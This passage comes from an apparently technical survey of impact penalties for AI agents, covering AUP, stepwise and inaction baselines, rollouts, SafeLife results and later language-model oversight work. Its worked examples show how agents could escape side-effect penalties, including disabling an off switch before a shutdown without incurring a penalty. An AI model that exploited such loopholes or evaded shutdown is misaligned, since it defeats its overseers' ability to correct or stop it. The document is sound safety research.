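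Turner and colleagues describe AUP as a penalty on distance travelled. The attainable utilities serve as coordinates, and when the agent acts, AUP penalizes the distance between where the action takes it and where the no-op would have left it. Suppose the agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt. At the next step, the vase is off the belt whether the agent acts or not, so leaving it there adds no penalty. Putting it back would bring its own penalty and would not cancel the earlier one. This removes the incentive to offset. It also means that AUP penalizes a robot twice if it pushes a crate aside and later pushes it back, even though the crate ends up where it started.

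### A vase that breaks two steps later

Krakovna and colleagues, who also recommended the stepwise baseline, noticed that it can miss the delayed effects of earlier actions. In the earlier example, an agent moves a vase from its shelf to a conveyor belt at step 0. The vase is on the belt at step 1 and breaks two steps later. Suppose the deviation measure just counts broken vases.

| Step | Actual world | Stepwise baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
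|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole, on the belt | whole, on the shelf | whole, on the shelf |
| 2 | whole, on the belt | whole, on the belt | whole, on the shelf |
| 3 | broken | broken | whole, on the shelf |

At step 1, the vase is in different places in the actual world and the stepwise baseline, but it is intact in both. The baseline for step 2 branches off from step 1, when the vase was already on the belt. The baseline for step 3 branches off from step 2, and a single no-op at that point doesn't save the vase, so it breaks in the baseline too. The agent therefore receives no penalty at any step.

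The length of the belt makes no difference. Under the stepwise baseline, a measure that compares only what is visible now misses every delayed effect, because the baseline always includes the cause before the effect appears. Counting the vase's position as well would not help much, because the agent would be penalized for moving the vase, but no more for moving it to the belt than to another shelf.

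### Effects the agent could still undo

AUP compares Q-values rather than what is visible now. A Q-value adds up rewards over the whole future, so it can fall long before anything breaks. Whether AUP penalizes the agent for putting the vase on the belt depends on whether the agent could still take it off.

Suppose the belt runs behind a glass screen, so the agent cannot get the vase back. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the one auxiliary function give 1 for each step the vase is whole. Doing nothing at step 0 keeps the vase whole forever, so the Q-value is 10. Putting the vase on the belt keeps it whole at steps 0, 1 and 2, so the Q-value is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. The penalty, before scaling, is 7.29, and the agent receives it at step 0, three steps before the vase breaks. Smashing the vase at step 0 would give a penalty of 9. The delay reduces the penalty only through discounting, but the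 reduction can be large. If the vase broke at step 30, the penalty would be about 0.42.

Without the screen, the agent can still lift the vase off the belt at step 1 or step 2, and an agent that cared only about keeping the vase whole would do so. The Q-value of putting the vase on the belt is therefore 10, the same as for doing nothing, and the penalty is 0. But this Q-value is calculated as if the agent will do whatever is best for the auxiliary function from step 1 on, when the real agent will do whatever is best for its task and has no reason to come back for the vase.

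What happens next depends on when the agent leaves:

- If it walks away at step 1, it can no longer get back in time. A no-op would have kept the rescue possible for one more step, so the agent pays $10 - 1.9 = 8.1$.
- If it waits at step 1 and walks away at step 2, it pays nothing. Step 2 is the last chance to lift the vase off, and a no-op would miss that chance as well.

So the agent can put the vase on the belt, pause for one step and leave, and the vase breaks without any penalty. An agent that maximizes its total reward would pause, because losing one step reduces that total by far less than 8.1. AUP penalizes the agent for giving up an option by acting, but not for letting the option expire.

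Krakovna and colleagues present the escape as a general problem with the stepwise comparison, and their example is right for their belt gridworld, where the agent can lift the vase off. Turner and colleagues say more narrowly that the penalty is too small when the best policies for the auxiliary functions would bring about the change at the next step anyway. They write about gains in attainable utility, but the same reasoning covers a loss that those policies would prevent at the next step. The narrower statement is better for AUP, because effects that the agent can't undo reach the penalty even when they are delayed.

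There is also a range of cases in between, where undoing the effect would take several steps. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a bound that applies to them. Suppose that the agent can be sure of getting from state $s$ to state $s'$, and from $s'$ to $s$, within $k$ steps each. Then for any reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1,

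$$\big|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\big| \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

For AUP, the relevant states are the one that follows the agent's action and the one that follows the no-op. If the agent could get from either state to the other in one step, each auxiliary function can add at most 1 to the penalty at $\gamma = 0.996$. The limit rises to 9.8 for ten steps and about 83 for a hundred, and approaches 250 when there is no way back.

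The bound depends on how long undoing the change would take, not on how long the harm takes to arrive. This matches the belt example. If a second auxiliary function rewarded a broken vase, and the belt were the only way to break one, putting the vase on the belt now instead of one step later would raise that function's Q-value from 6.56 to 7.29. The penalty would then be 0.73 instead of 0, which is still below 1 and far less than the vase is worth to anyone who wants it intact.

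### Disabling the off switch early

The delayed effect is a loss in the vase example, but Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is a gain. The only auxiliary function, $R_{\text{on}}$, gives 1 for every step in which the agent is not in the shutdown state. The agent enters that state permanently unless it disables the off switch within the first two time steps. With $\gamma = 0.996$, staying on forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$ and being off is worth 0. If the comparison were with a world where the agent had already shut down, disabling the switch would bring a penalty of 250.

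For the one-step comparison at step 1, Turner and colleagues give 250 for disabling the switch and $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$ for doing nothing, a difference of 1. The 249 appears to be a slip. Number the steps from 1, so that the agent can disable the switch at step 1 or step 2 and is off from step 3 if it does neither, and count the reward for the state the agent is in. An agent that does nothing at step 1 is still on and collects 1. The best policy for $R_{\text{on}}$ then disables the switch at step 2 and keeps the agent on forever:

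$$Q_{R_{\text{on}}}(s_1,\varnothing) = 1 + 0.996 \times 250 = 250$$

The difference is therefore 0. The published figure leaves out the reward of 1 for the first step. Counting rewards when the agent enters a state, instead of while it is there, also gives a difference of 0, because the agent is on at step 2 either way.

Numbering the steps from 0 would make step 1 the last chance, and the result is then very different. In the numbering used here, the last chance is step 2:

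| When the agent disables the switch | Q-value of disabling | Q-value of the no-op | Penalty before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, with another chance to come | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Step 2, the last chance | 250 | 1 | 249 |

The slip does not affect Turner and colleagues' point. Even with their figures, the scaled penalty at $\lambda = 0.67$ would be $0.67 \times 1/249 \approx 0.003$, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The version of AUP that uses only this comparison disabled the switch in their gridworld.

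The corrected numbers make it clearer that the penalty depends on timing. An agent that disables the switch at the last moment is penalized by almost the full value of staying on, but if it does so one step earlier, it receives no penalty. This weakens the argument for penalizing gains as well as losses, which was that an agent that evaded shutdown would be penalized by the full value of staying on. With a one-step comparison, that holds only if shutdown is one step away. If operators announce a shutdown one minute ahead and the agent acts once a second, it can disable the switch without penalty in any of the first 59 seconds. Giving the agent more notice, which people might do for good reasons, gives it more chances to do this.

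$R_{\text{on}}$ is deliberately simple, but random reward functions probably have the same problem. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that includes both AUP papers, proves that in a range of settings most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. If that holds for the auxiliary functions, their optimal policies will mostly disable the switch at the next opportunity, so one no-op hardly changes their Q-values. Turner says the dissertation does not contain a method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

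### AUP in SafeLife

These examples are all tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test for side effects and concluded that AUP and similar measures needed further research before they could work in environments with many changing states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells for reward. Removing one cell can make a whole pattern collapse over the following steps, so SafeLife is well suited to studying delayed effects.

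In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli noted that "chaos unfolds over time" in SafeLife, whereas side effects in the old gridworlds were immediate. Their penalty still compares each action with one step of doing nothing, averages the result over the auxiliary functions, and multiplies it by $\lambda$. They dropped the scale, and neither the formula nor the training procedure contains an inaction rollout.

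Most of the changes were needed because SafeLife has billions of states, so the agent could not use a table or learn Q-values for arbitrary random functions. Instead, it moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward function. A second network learned the Q-values for this function over a million steps. The agent then trained on the task for 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

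The researchers scored side effects at the end of each episode by comparing the green cells, which the task reward ignores, with how those cells would have been if the world had evolved naturally for the same number of steps. This is close to an initial inaction baseline, applied once. The score therefore includes any delayed damage that appears before the episode ends, although the agent's training penalty looks only one step ahead.

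In the easiest of the four tasks, AUP had 27.8% of the side effects of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. In a task with random spawners that keep creating new cells, it had 39% of PPO's side effects and 111% of its reward. AUP did less well in the other two tasks. It had three quarters of PPO's side effects in one, and in the other it had 63% of them and earned less reward than PPO.

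An agent penalized for differences from the starting state did better than AUP on side effects in some of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but in tasks with spawners it wandered around and usually earned no reward. The starting-state baseline evidently still works poorly in a changing world when the environment is larger.

These are good results for a one-step penalty, and they fit the analysis of reversibility. An agent that wrecks a pattern usually can't rebuild it at the next step, so its Q-values can fall as soon as the damage begins. But Turner and colleagues neither tested a version with rollouts nor separated immediate from delayed damage, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining harm came from the one-step comparison. They also evaluated the agents in the environments where they trained, and the results depended on which environments the random generator produced.

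In their experiments, one auxiliary function was enough and agents with four or eight did worse, whereas in the small gridworlds more functions had reduced side effects. The researchers suspect that optimal values are so strongly correlated across reward functions that destroying a pattern will change the optimal value for any one of them. That would explain why one function is enough, but not why agents with more did worse.

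They also mention that some environments lack a no-op and that an agent may have distant effects that do not show up in its auxiliary Q-values. In SafeLife, even the no-op can have effects, because cells next to the agent cannot come to life or die. An agent that stops beside a moving pattern keeps part of it frozen, and the one-step penalty for staying there is 0.

### The one-step comparison since 2025

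*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the two reasons Turner and colleagues gave. The agent is penalized only once for an action, and it is not penalized for doing nothing. The paper's gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. The agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. Vats are on or near its route, and some contain a trapped person.

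Tong and colleagues' side-effect penalty averages the one-step drop in Q-value over a set of random reward functions. It ignores gains and includes no rollouts. Used alone, it protected vats as intended. In the simplest layout, the agent left 99.5% of the vats whole, against 3.8% without the penalty. But when a person was in the vat, the agent rescued them in only 0.3% of episodes, because leaving someone there counts as a no-op and incurs no penalty. Adding a separate empathy reward, which evaluates the same Q-values from the other person's position, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

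The experiment does not test delayed effects, because a vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it and the trapped person never moves. The agent's method of learning Q-values could also cause errors in a less predictable world. It replaces an estimate only when it finds a higher one, so after one lucky rescue it would keep treating that rescue as available. An agent that overestimates what it can undo will receive too small a penalty for things that go wrong later. Ignoring gains also removes whatever protection the absolute value gave against disabling an off switch.

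Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same formula to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models, simple checks or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0(s)$ is the baseline action in state $s$. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus $\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$. There is no scale, because the system adjusts $\lambda_t$ as it runs, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after a harmless one until the rate of harm settles near a target.

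The baseline action is not always a no-op. In the coding experiment, an agent writes three candidate patches for a software problem, and the baseline is the one it produced in the fewest working steps. In the experiment with text-based games, which have no action for doing nothing, the baseline is the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The baseline is staying put only in a small gridworld. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action causes no harm, so their baseline is closer to the safe policy that Lindner and colleagues wanted than to what happens by default.

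Their theorem on "delayed feedback" covers a different kind of delay, in which the system learns up to $D$ rounds later whether an action was harmful. The limit on the average rate of harm then rises by $D/(t+1)$ after round $t$, an increase that shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. Someone still has to trace the harm back to the action. The penalty itself has no rollout, so it takes account of later consequences only if an overseer anticipates them when scoring the action. This is feasible for a patch with a hidden security flaw, because the flaw is already in the code, even though the harm comes when somebody exploits it.

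In the games, an agent can still avoid the penalty for delayed effects. The loss in that experiment counts violations beyond the minimum that any available action would involve. Overman and Bayati chose this so that the agent incurs no loss when no safe choice exists. But suppose that an earlier choice, harmless in itself, has led the agent into a scene where every option hurts someone. The least harmful option is now the baseline, so an agent that takes it incurs no penalty and no loss. The harm is a delayed effect of the earlier choice, but it has become part of the baseline, like the vase on the belt.

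## Inaction rollouts, which predict what follows if the agent stops now

The one-step comparison misses the vase on the belt because it ends before the vase breaks. The usual repair is to let both worlds run on for a while and compare them later. The forecast of what happens in the meantime is an inaction rollout, a sequence of predicted states in which the agent takes only no-ops. At every step, the calculation goes like this:

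1. Predict the state that follows the agent's action, and then the states that follow if the agent does nothing more.
2. Predict the state that follows a no-op, and then the states that follow if the agent still does nothing.
3. Compare the two forecasts and subtract a penalty for the difference.

For the agent that moves a vase from its shelf to a conveyor belt at step 0, the two forecasts look like this:

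```
step            0            1            2            3              9

action, then    s0 -place--> on belt ---> on belt ---> broken ... --> broken
only no-ops     |
                |
only no-ops     +--no-op---> on shelf --> on shelf --> on shelf ... > on shelf
```

The agent now receives the penalty for the broken vase at step 0, three steps before it breaks. At step 1, the calculation starts again from the actual state, where the vase is already on the belt. The vase breaks in both new forecasts, so the agent receives no second penalty. If the agent's action is a no-op, the two forecasts are identical and the penalty is still 0.

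### One later step or all of them

There are two ways to compare the forecasts. The simpler one looks at a single later moment. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $I^k(s)$ the state that follows $s$ after $k$ no-ops. Naiff and Goel write the comparison with a window of $\tau$ steps, and with attainable utility as the deviation measure the penalty is

$$\sum_{i}\Big|V_{i}\big(I^{\tau-1}(T(s,a))\big) - V_{i}\big(I^{\tau}(s)\big)\Big|$$

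Both states lie $\tau$ steps after $s$, and $V_i$ is the attainable utility for the $i$-th auxiliary function.

Turner and colleagues used this kind of comparison for their planning agents, but ended every forecast at time step 9 instead of a fixed number of steps ahead. Forecasts are therefore long for early actions and shrink to almost nothing by step 8. This matters little on a small board where everything of interest happens in the first few steps, but a longer task would need a forecast window that moves forward with each step.

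Krakovna and colleagues object that a single comparison leaves out every effect that comes after it. They average over the whole forecast instead, giving less weight to later steps. For each source of value $x$, which can be an auxiliary reward function or the reachability of some state, they define the rollout value

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The penalty compares the rollout value of the current state with that of the stepwise baseline:

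$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big)$$

where $w_x$ is a weight and $f$ is either the absolute value or the loss-only function $\max(\cdot, 0)$.

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to calculate this. The rollout value of a state is a mixture of its own value and the rollout value of the state one no-op later:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s))$$

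The paper prints the formula with the last term inside the bracket, as $(1-\gamma)\big(V_x(s) + \gamma RV_x(I(s))\big)$, which doesn't follow from the definition. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this would shrink the weights on successive states to 0.1, 0.009 and 0.00081. It is presumably a slip in the write-up, but anyone who copied the printed formula would get a penalty that delayed effects barely change.

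### The vase and the off switch with a forecast

Under one-step AUP, the agent could put the vase on the belt, pause for one step and leave without penalty. A rollout closes this loophole, because in the forecast the agent never comes back for the vase.

The auxiliary function is the same, giving 1 for each step the vase is whole, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the vase stays on the shelf, its attainable utility is 10 at every step of the forecast. If the vase is on the belt, the attainable utility is 10 at steps 1 and 2, when the agent could still lift it off, and 0 from step 3. Comparing the two forecasts only at step 9 gives a penalty of 10 at step 0. The rollout value of the state with the vase on the belt is $0.1 \times (10 + 9) = 1.9$, so the averaged version gives a penalty of $10 - 1.9 = 8.1$. Pausing before leaving no longer helps the agent, because the penalty was already applied at step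 0.

In the off-switch example, one-step AUP gives no penalty for disabling the switch at step 1, because the agent could still disable it at step 2. An inaction rollout assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing after a no-op, so the agent is off from step 3 and its attainable utility is 0. If the agent disables the switch, the rollout gives an attainable utility of 250. The penalty before scaling is therefore 250 at the first opportunity as well as the last.

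Whether that is enough depends on $\lambda$. The following calculation is a rough one and does not come from Turner and colleagues. It ignores discounting and the small penalties for moving around, and it uses their scale, which at step 1 is also 250. Reaching the goal is worth $1-\lambda$, as before. With $\lambda = 0.67$:

| | Disabling the switch | Reaching the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
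| Without rollouts | about 0 | 1 − 0.67 | about 0.33 |
| With rollouts | about −0.67 | 1 − 0.67 | about −0.34 |
| Leaving the switch alone | none | never happens | 0 |

At $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent without rollouts does better by disabling the switch, while the agent with rollouts does better by letting itself be shut down. Disabling the switch earns a total of $1-\lambda$ without rollouts and $1-2\lambda$ with them. The agent without rollouts should therefore leave the switch alone only when $\lambda$ is above 1, as Turner and colleagues observed. The agent with rollouts should leave it alone whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.5, which fits its good behaviour at 0.67. Turner and colleagues varied $\lambda$ only for the agent without rollouts, so the second threshold is untested.

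### Seven agents in five gridworlds

The evidence that rollouts work comes mostly from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time to find out which parts matter. Turner and colleagues ran it in 2019 in five gridworlds:

- **Options:** a crate stands between the agent and the goal, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner for good.
- **Damage:** a person paces back and forth across the agent's path, and the agent should not bump into them.
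- **Correction:** the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch, and it can reach the goal only by disabling it. The best outcome is to leave the switch alone and never finish.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person who should receive it, and the agent should not block it.

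The agents earned a reward of 1 for completing the task. The researchers also recorded a penalty of 2, hidden from the agent, if it caused the side effect that the gridworld tests for. An agent passes if it achieves the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
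| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Any penalty was enough to pass Options and Damage, where the harm is immediate. Correction and Offset are harder to pass together. The initial inaction baseline passes Correction, because the agent is off in the world where it never acted, and disabling the switch is a large change from that world. It fails Offset, as it did in the earlier conveyor belt example. Stepwise AUP without rollouts passes Offset but fails Correction.

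The other failures in Correction have different causes. The loss-only agent and the relative reachability agent failed because they counted only losses, and staying on is a gain. The agent with the starting-state baseline did forecast the results of its own actions, but it compared them with a state in which it could still disable the switch, so staying on looked like no change.

The two AUP agents compared in the table differ in more than their use of rollouts. The agent without rollouts was a Q-learner that learned from experience, while the one with them planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the gridworld. The rollouts are still the more likely explanation for the different results, since the arithmetic above predicts both results, including the exception at $\lambda > 1$. Turner and colleagues also found that the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it covered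 the relevant events.

They expected relative reachability to pass all five gridworlds too if it had the stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty, but they did not run that version. Krakovna and colleagues ran stepwise relative reachability with rollouts in their sushi, vase and box gridworlds, and it did well in all three. But none of those gridworlds rewards the agent for setting off a delayed effect, so the results are little evidence about the rollouts. The main test of the repair is therefore one gridworld with an off switch. The SafeLife experiments of 2020 and the stepwise penalties of 2025 and 2026 did not use rollouts.

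### What a forecast needs and what it leaves out

Unlike a one-step penalty, a rollout has to predict states that the agent won't visit. The agents in these experiments used a perfect model to predict them, and Krakovna and colleagues left learning without such a model to future work.

Rollouts can also take a lot of computation. If a robot acts once a second and forecasts a day ahead, it has to predict 172,800 states for every action it considers, half of them for the no-op. The recursive formula avoids this by storing one rollout value per state, at least when the number of states is small. These values form an ordinary value function for an agent that always idles and collects $(1-\gamma)V_x(s)$ at each step, so in principle an agent could learn them by trying a single no-op in each state and linking the results.

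The recursion assumes that a no-op in a given state always leads to the same next state. This assumption fails in the off-switch gridworld, so Krakovna and colleagues have no results there for the stepwise baseline. If the next state is simply random, averaging over the possible next states seems enough for relative reachability and attainable utility. Averaging would not be enough if the next state depends on something the current state leaves out, such as the number of steps until shutdown. Unreachability is harder to extend to random transitions because it compares the two forecasts state by state, and the same chance event could turn out differently in each.

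The penalty also depends on the forecast horizon. Suppose the belt is longer and the vase breaks at step 30. A single comparison at step 9 gives a penalty of 0, because in the forecast the vase is still on the belt and the agent could still lift it off. The average over all steps gives $10 \times 0.9^{29} \approx 0.47$, against 8.1 for the short belt, so an agent that has the choice will prefer the longer belt, although the vase ends up just as broken. The off switch has the same problem. If the agent gets a minute's notice of shutdown and its forecasts cover 30 seconds, it can disable the switch without any penalty for about the first half-minute.

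A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to late effects but less to temporary ones. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a vase that breaks at step 30 receives 97% of the full penalty, while blocking a fire exit for ten steps receives only 1% of the penalty for blocking it forever. Comparing outcomes only once, at a late step, misses the blocked exit entirely if it is clear again by then. A designer could use the larger of an early and a late difference, but would then have to choose two horizons instead of one.

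Long forecasts are also a problem in chaotic environments, where small differences grow over time. Lindner and colleagues point out that the state after almost any action in such an environment will differ greatly from the state after a no-op. The agent then receives a large penalty for everything, including moving, and a penalty weight low enough to let it move may be too low to deter real damage. They consider this tolerable when the environment is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, but serious when it is sensitive to the ordinary actions that most tasks require. They also expect the problem to get worse as agents get better at prediction, because agents that predict poorly don't foresee the large effects of small actions.

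Rollouts presumably make this worse, since they give a small difference more time to grow. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual forecasts, much as Armstrong and Levinstein did. Storms can start in many ways unrelated to the agent, so a footstep would hardly change the probability of a storm on any given day, even though it changes which storms occur. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method built on this idea.

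### Jumps, bends and spilled coffee

Even a perfect forecast describes an odd scenario, in which the agent takes one more action and then stops forever. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The agent intends to land properly, but the rollout includes no actions after the jump, so the agent cannot plan for the landing.

Suppose the value is 1 while the robot is undamaged and 0 afterwards, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot jumps across a gap and is in the air for one step. In the forecast it does nothing to land, so it falls. The rollout value is 0.1, against 1 for standing still, so the penalty is 0.9, the same as for throwing itself into the gap on purpose. The robot gets this penalty for every jump, no matter how many it has landed.

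This penalty has some justification. Somebody might switch the robot off in mid-air, and a plan that is safe only if the robot completes it is riskier than one it can safely abandon at any moment. But the forecast treats that interruption as certain, and a designer worried about it would presumably want to weight it by its probability.

Driving produces a different error. Krakovna and colleagues used the example of a winding road to object to no-ops in general, and Naiff and Goel extend the objection to every task in which a sudden interruption does harm. Suppose the road bends every five steps, and the car crashes on the next step if the agent doesn't steer round a bend. The value is 1 while the car is whole. If the agent does nothing at a bend, the car crashes at once, so the baseline's rollout value is 0. If the agent steers, it does nothing afterwards in the forecast, so the car stays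 on the road for five more steps and then crashes at the next bend, which gives a rollout value of $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$.

With an absolute penalty, the agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.41 at every bend for keeping the car on the road, or 41 over a hundred bends. It receives no penalty for crashing, since the no-op also crashes the car. A loss-only penalty does not penalize steering, because steering only raises the value, but it also does not penalize disabling an off switch. A single comparison at a late step would give steering no penalty if the car has crashed in both forecasts by then.

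The jumping robot's penalty is too large because a disaster occurs only in the forecast that includes its action. A forecast disaster can also make a penalty too small, as when a driving agent knocks over a cup of coffee. In a parked car, the penalty is 1, because the cup would otherwise have stayed full. On the road, four steps before the forecast crash, the penalty is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, because the cup in the baseline forecast stays full only until the crash. The penalty is 0 if the agent knocks the cup over at the bend, or if the forecasts are compared only once, late in the rollout. The crash occurs in both forecasts and hides smaller effects such as the spill.

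### Forecasting with a policy other than no-ops

Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop other rollout policies, and suggest the agent's current policy as one option. They consider no-ops the logical choice for the baseline forecast, so the agent's policy would be used only in the forecast that follows its action. A designer could also use the policy in both forecasts. The penalties below are based on the earlier assumptions, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 1 for an intact vase, robot or car, and an absolute penalty. Under its current policy, the agent puts the vase on the belt and leaves it there, lands its jumps and steers round bends.

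| Policy after the action | Policy after the no-op | Placing the vase | Waiting one step before placing it | Jumping the gap | Steering round a bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops | No-ops | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Agent's own | No-ops | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent's own | Agent's own | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A sensible penalty would be about 0.81 for placing the vase and 0 for everything else, and none of the three combinations achieves this.

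The mixed version lets the robot land, but it also penalizes doing nothing. An agent that waits for one step still plans to place the vase, so the forecast after its no-op ends with a broken vase, while the baseline forecast does not. The agent receives a penalty of 0.73 for waiting, and would be penalized again for each further step it waited. This brings back the repeated penalties that the stepwise baseline was supposed to remove.

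If both forecasts follow the agent's own policy, waiting carries no penalty, but placing the vase on the belt carries almost none either. After a no-op, the agent would put the vase on the belt one step later, so the vase breaks in both forecasts and the penalty covers only the one-step difference. Similarly, an agent whose policy is to disable the off switch would do so one step after the no-op, so the penalty for disabling it at the first opportunity falls back to roughly 0. One-step AUP has the same weakness, except that the policy that would act next is the best one for an auxiliary function instead of the agent's own.

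The penalty for steering rises in both versions, because the car now stays on the road for good after the agent steers, while a single no-op at the bend still wrecks it. Changing the policy after the first step can't help if the first no-op already wrecks the car.

The penalty is also circular, because it depends on the agent's policy and training changes that policy to reduce the penalty. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the state and the action, but here it can change as the policy changes. An agent could lower its penalty by changing what it would do in situations that occur only in the forecast.

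Naiff and Goel consider having the agent commit to a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and comparing the result with $\tau$ steps of doing nothing. A robot can then plan its landing as part of the jump. But within the window, this is the same as the initial inaction baseline starting from the current state, so an agent that rescues a vase during the window has a reason to put it back before the window closes. The penalty also doesn't count effects that come after the window. Naiff and Goel think this may be an acceptable compromise, because offsetting is less dangerous over a short window.

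Another option is to replace the no-op with a modest default policy. For a car, this could be a policy that just follows the road, which Krakovna and colleagues mention as a better choice than inaction. Both forecasts then contain a car that is still driving, so spilled coffee shows up as a difference between them. If the default policy also supplies the first step of the baseline, steering round a bend isn't penalized either. The penalty was meant to save designers from writing such a policy for every task, so they could instead train a deliberately weak agent and use its behavior as the default.

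Any default other than inaction also excuses the harm that the default itself causes. If the weak driver regularly clips wing mirrors, the real agent can clip them too without penalty. A helpful default can also excuse harm. Suppose a household robot's default policy is to tidy up, which includes taking vases off conveyor belts. The forecast then includes the vase's rescue, so the agent can leave a vase on the belt without penalty and never come back for it.

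A designer could also compare the agent's behaviour with what people expect it to do. This matches ordinary judgements about traffic better than a no-op does. Compared with a no-op, staying awake at the wheel has an enormous effect on everyone else, because the alternative is unconscious drivers on the road. If the baseline is expected behaviour, normal driving has almost no impact and falling asleep has a large one.

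This plausibly describes what people find surprising or important, but it is difficult to turn into a penalty. Someone would have to find out what people expect in each situation, and those people may disagree or have no definite expectation. Expectations also adapt to the agent. If a robot often knocks things over, people come to expect breakages, and the penalty for each one falls.

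## Effects the task requires, and why the agent does not clean them up

With an inaction rollout, an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt receives the penalty for the broken vase straight away. This deters the agent if it could have left the vase alone. In 2020, Krakovna argued in both her forum post and the paper on future tasks that the penalty works badly when the agent can't do its task without starting the process that causes the harm. The agent receives the full penalty when it acts, whether or not it later prevents the harm. From then on the harm is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

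### The open door

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to go from its house to a store. It must open the door to get out, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by taking one extra step to close the door behind it.

```
at home --open--> outside,   --leave open--> vase broken --> store, vase broken
                  door open
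                     |
                     +--------close--------> door closed --> store, vase whole
```

Suppose reaching the store gives a reward of 1, a broken vase brings a penalty of 0.3, and the extra step reduces the reward by 0.05. For simplicity, there is no discounting, and the initial inaction baseline applies its penalty once, when the agent arrives at the store.

Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, opening the door brings a penalty of 0.3, because the vase breaks in the forecast after this action but not in the forecast after a no-op. Once the agent is outside, a no-op leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open brings no further penalty. If the agent closes the door, the vase survives only in the forecast after that action. An absolute measure counts this difference as another 0.3, and a loss-only measure ignores it.

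| Penalty | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, loss-only | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.65 |
| Initial inaction | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

Only the initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door. In that baseline, the vase stays whole because the agent never goes out, so the agent avoids a penalty by keeping the vase whole in the actual world.

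A larger penalty weight doesn't change the result for the stepwise baseline. Under the loss-only measure, closing the door is worse than leaving it open by 0.05 at any weight, and under the absolute measure the disadvantage grows with the weight. The early penalty can affect only whether the agent opens the door, and it can deter a trip the agent could have made safely. If the trip is worth 0.2, the agent stays at home, because going out would give it −0.1 at best. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent would go out, close the door to protect the vase, and earn 0.15.

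Rollouts do give the agent an incentive to protect the vase if it can fit a spring to the door before opening it. Suppose fitting the spring also reduces its reward by 0.05. The door then swings shut in the forecast, the vase survives, and opening the door brings no penalty, so the total is 0.95. The agent will therefore fit a spring, even though it won't close the door by hand. This makes some sense, because the spring works even if someone switches the agent off just after it opens the door. But many kinds of damage can't be prevented by setting up a safeguard like this in advance.

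A designer could instead give the agent credit when its action improves on the no-op. Closing the door would then return the 0.3, for a total of 0.95. But the agent would also get credit for taking the sushi from the person about to eat it, because the sushi survives only if the agent steps in. To credit the agent only for undoing its own effects, the designer would have to know which effects the agent caused, and that requires a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted.

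### The red light

Vika's forum post describes a version with higher stakes. An agent drives a car along a straight road and earns its reward at the far end. It needs to accelerate once, after which the car keeps a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

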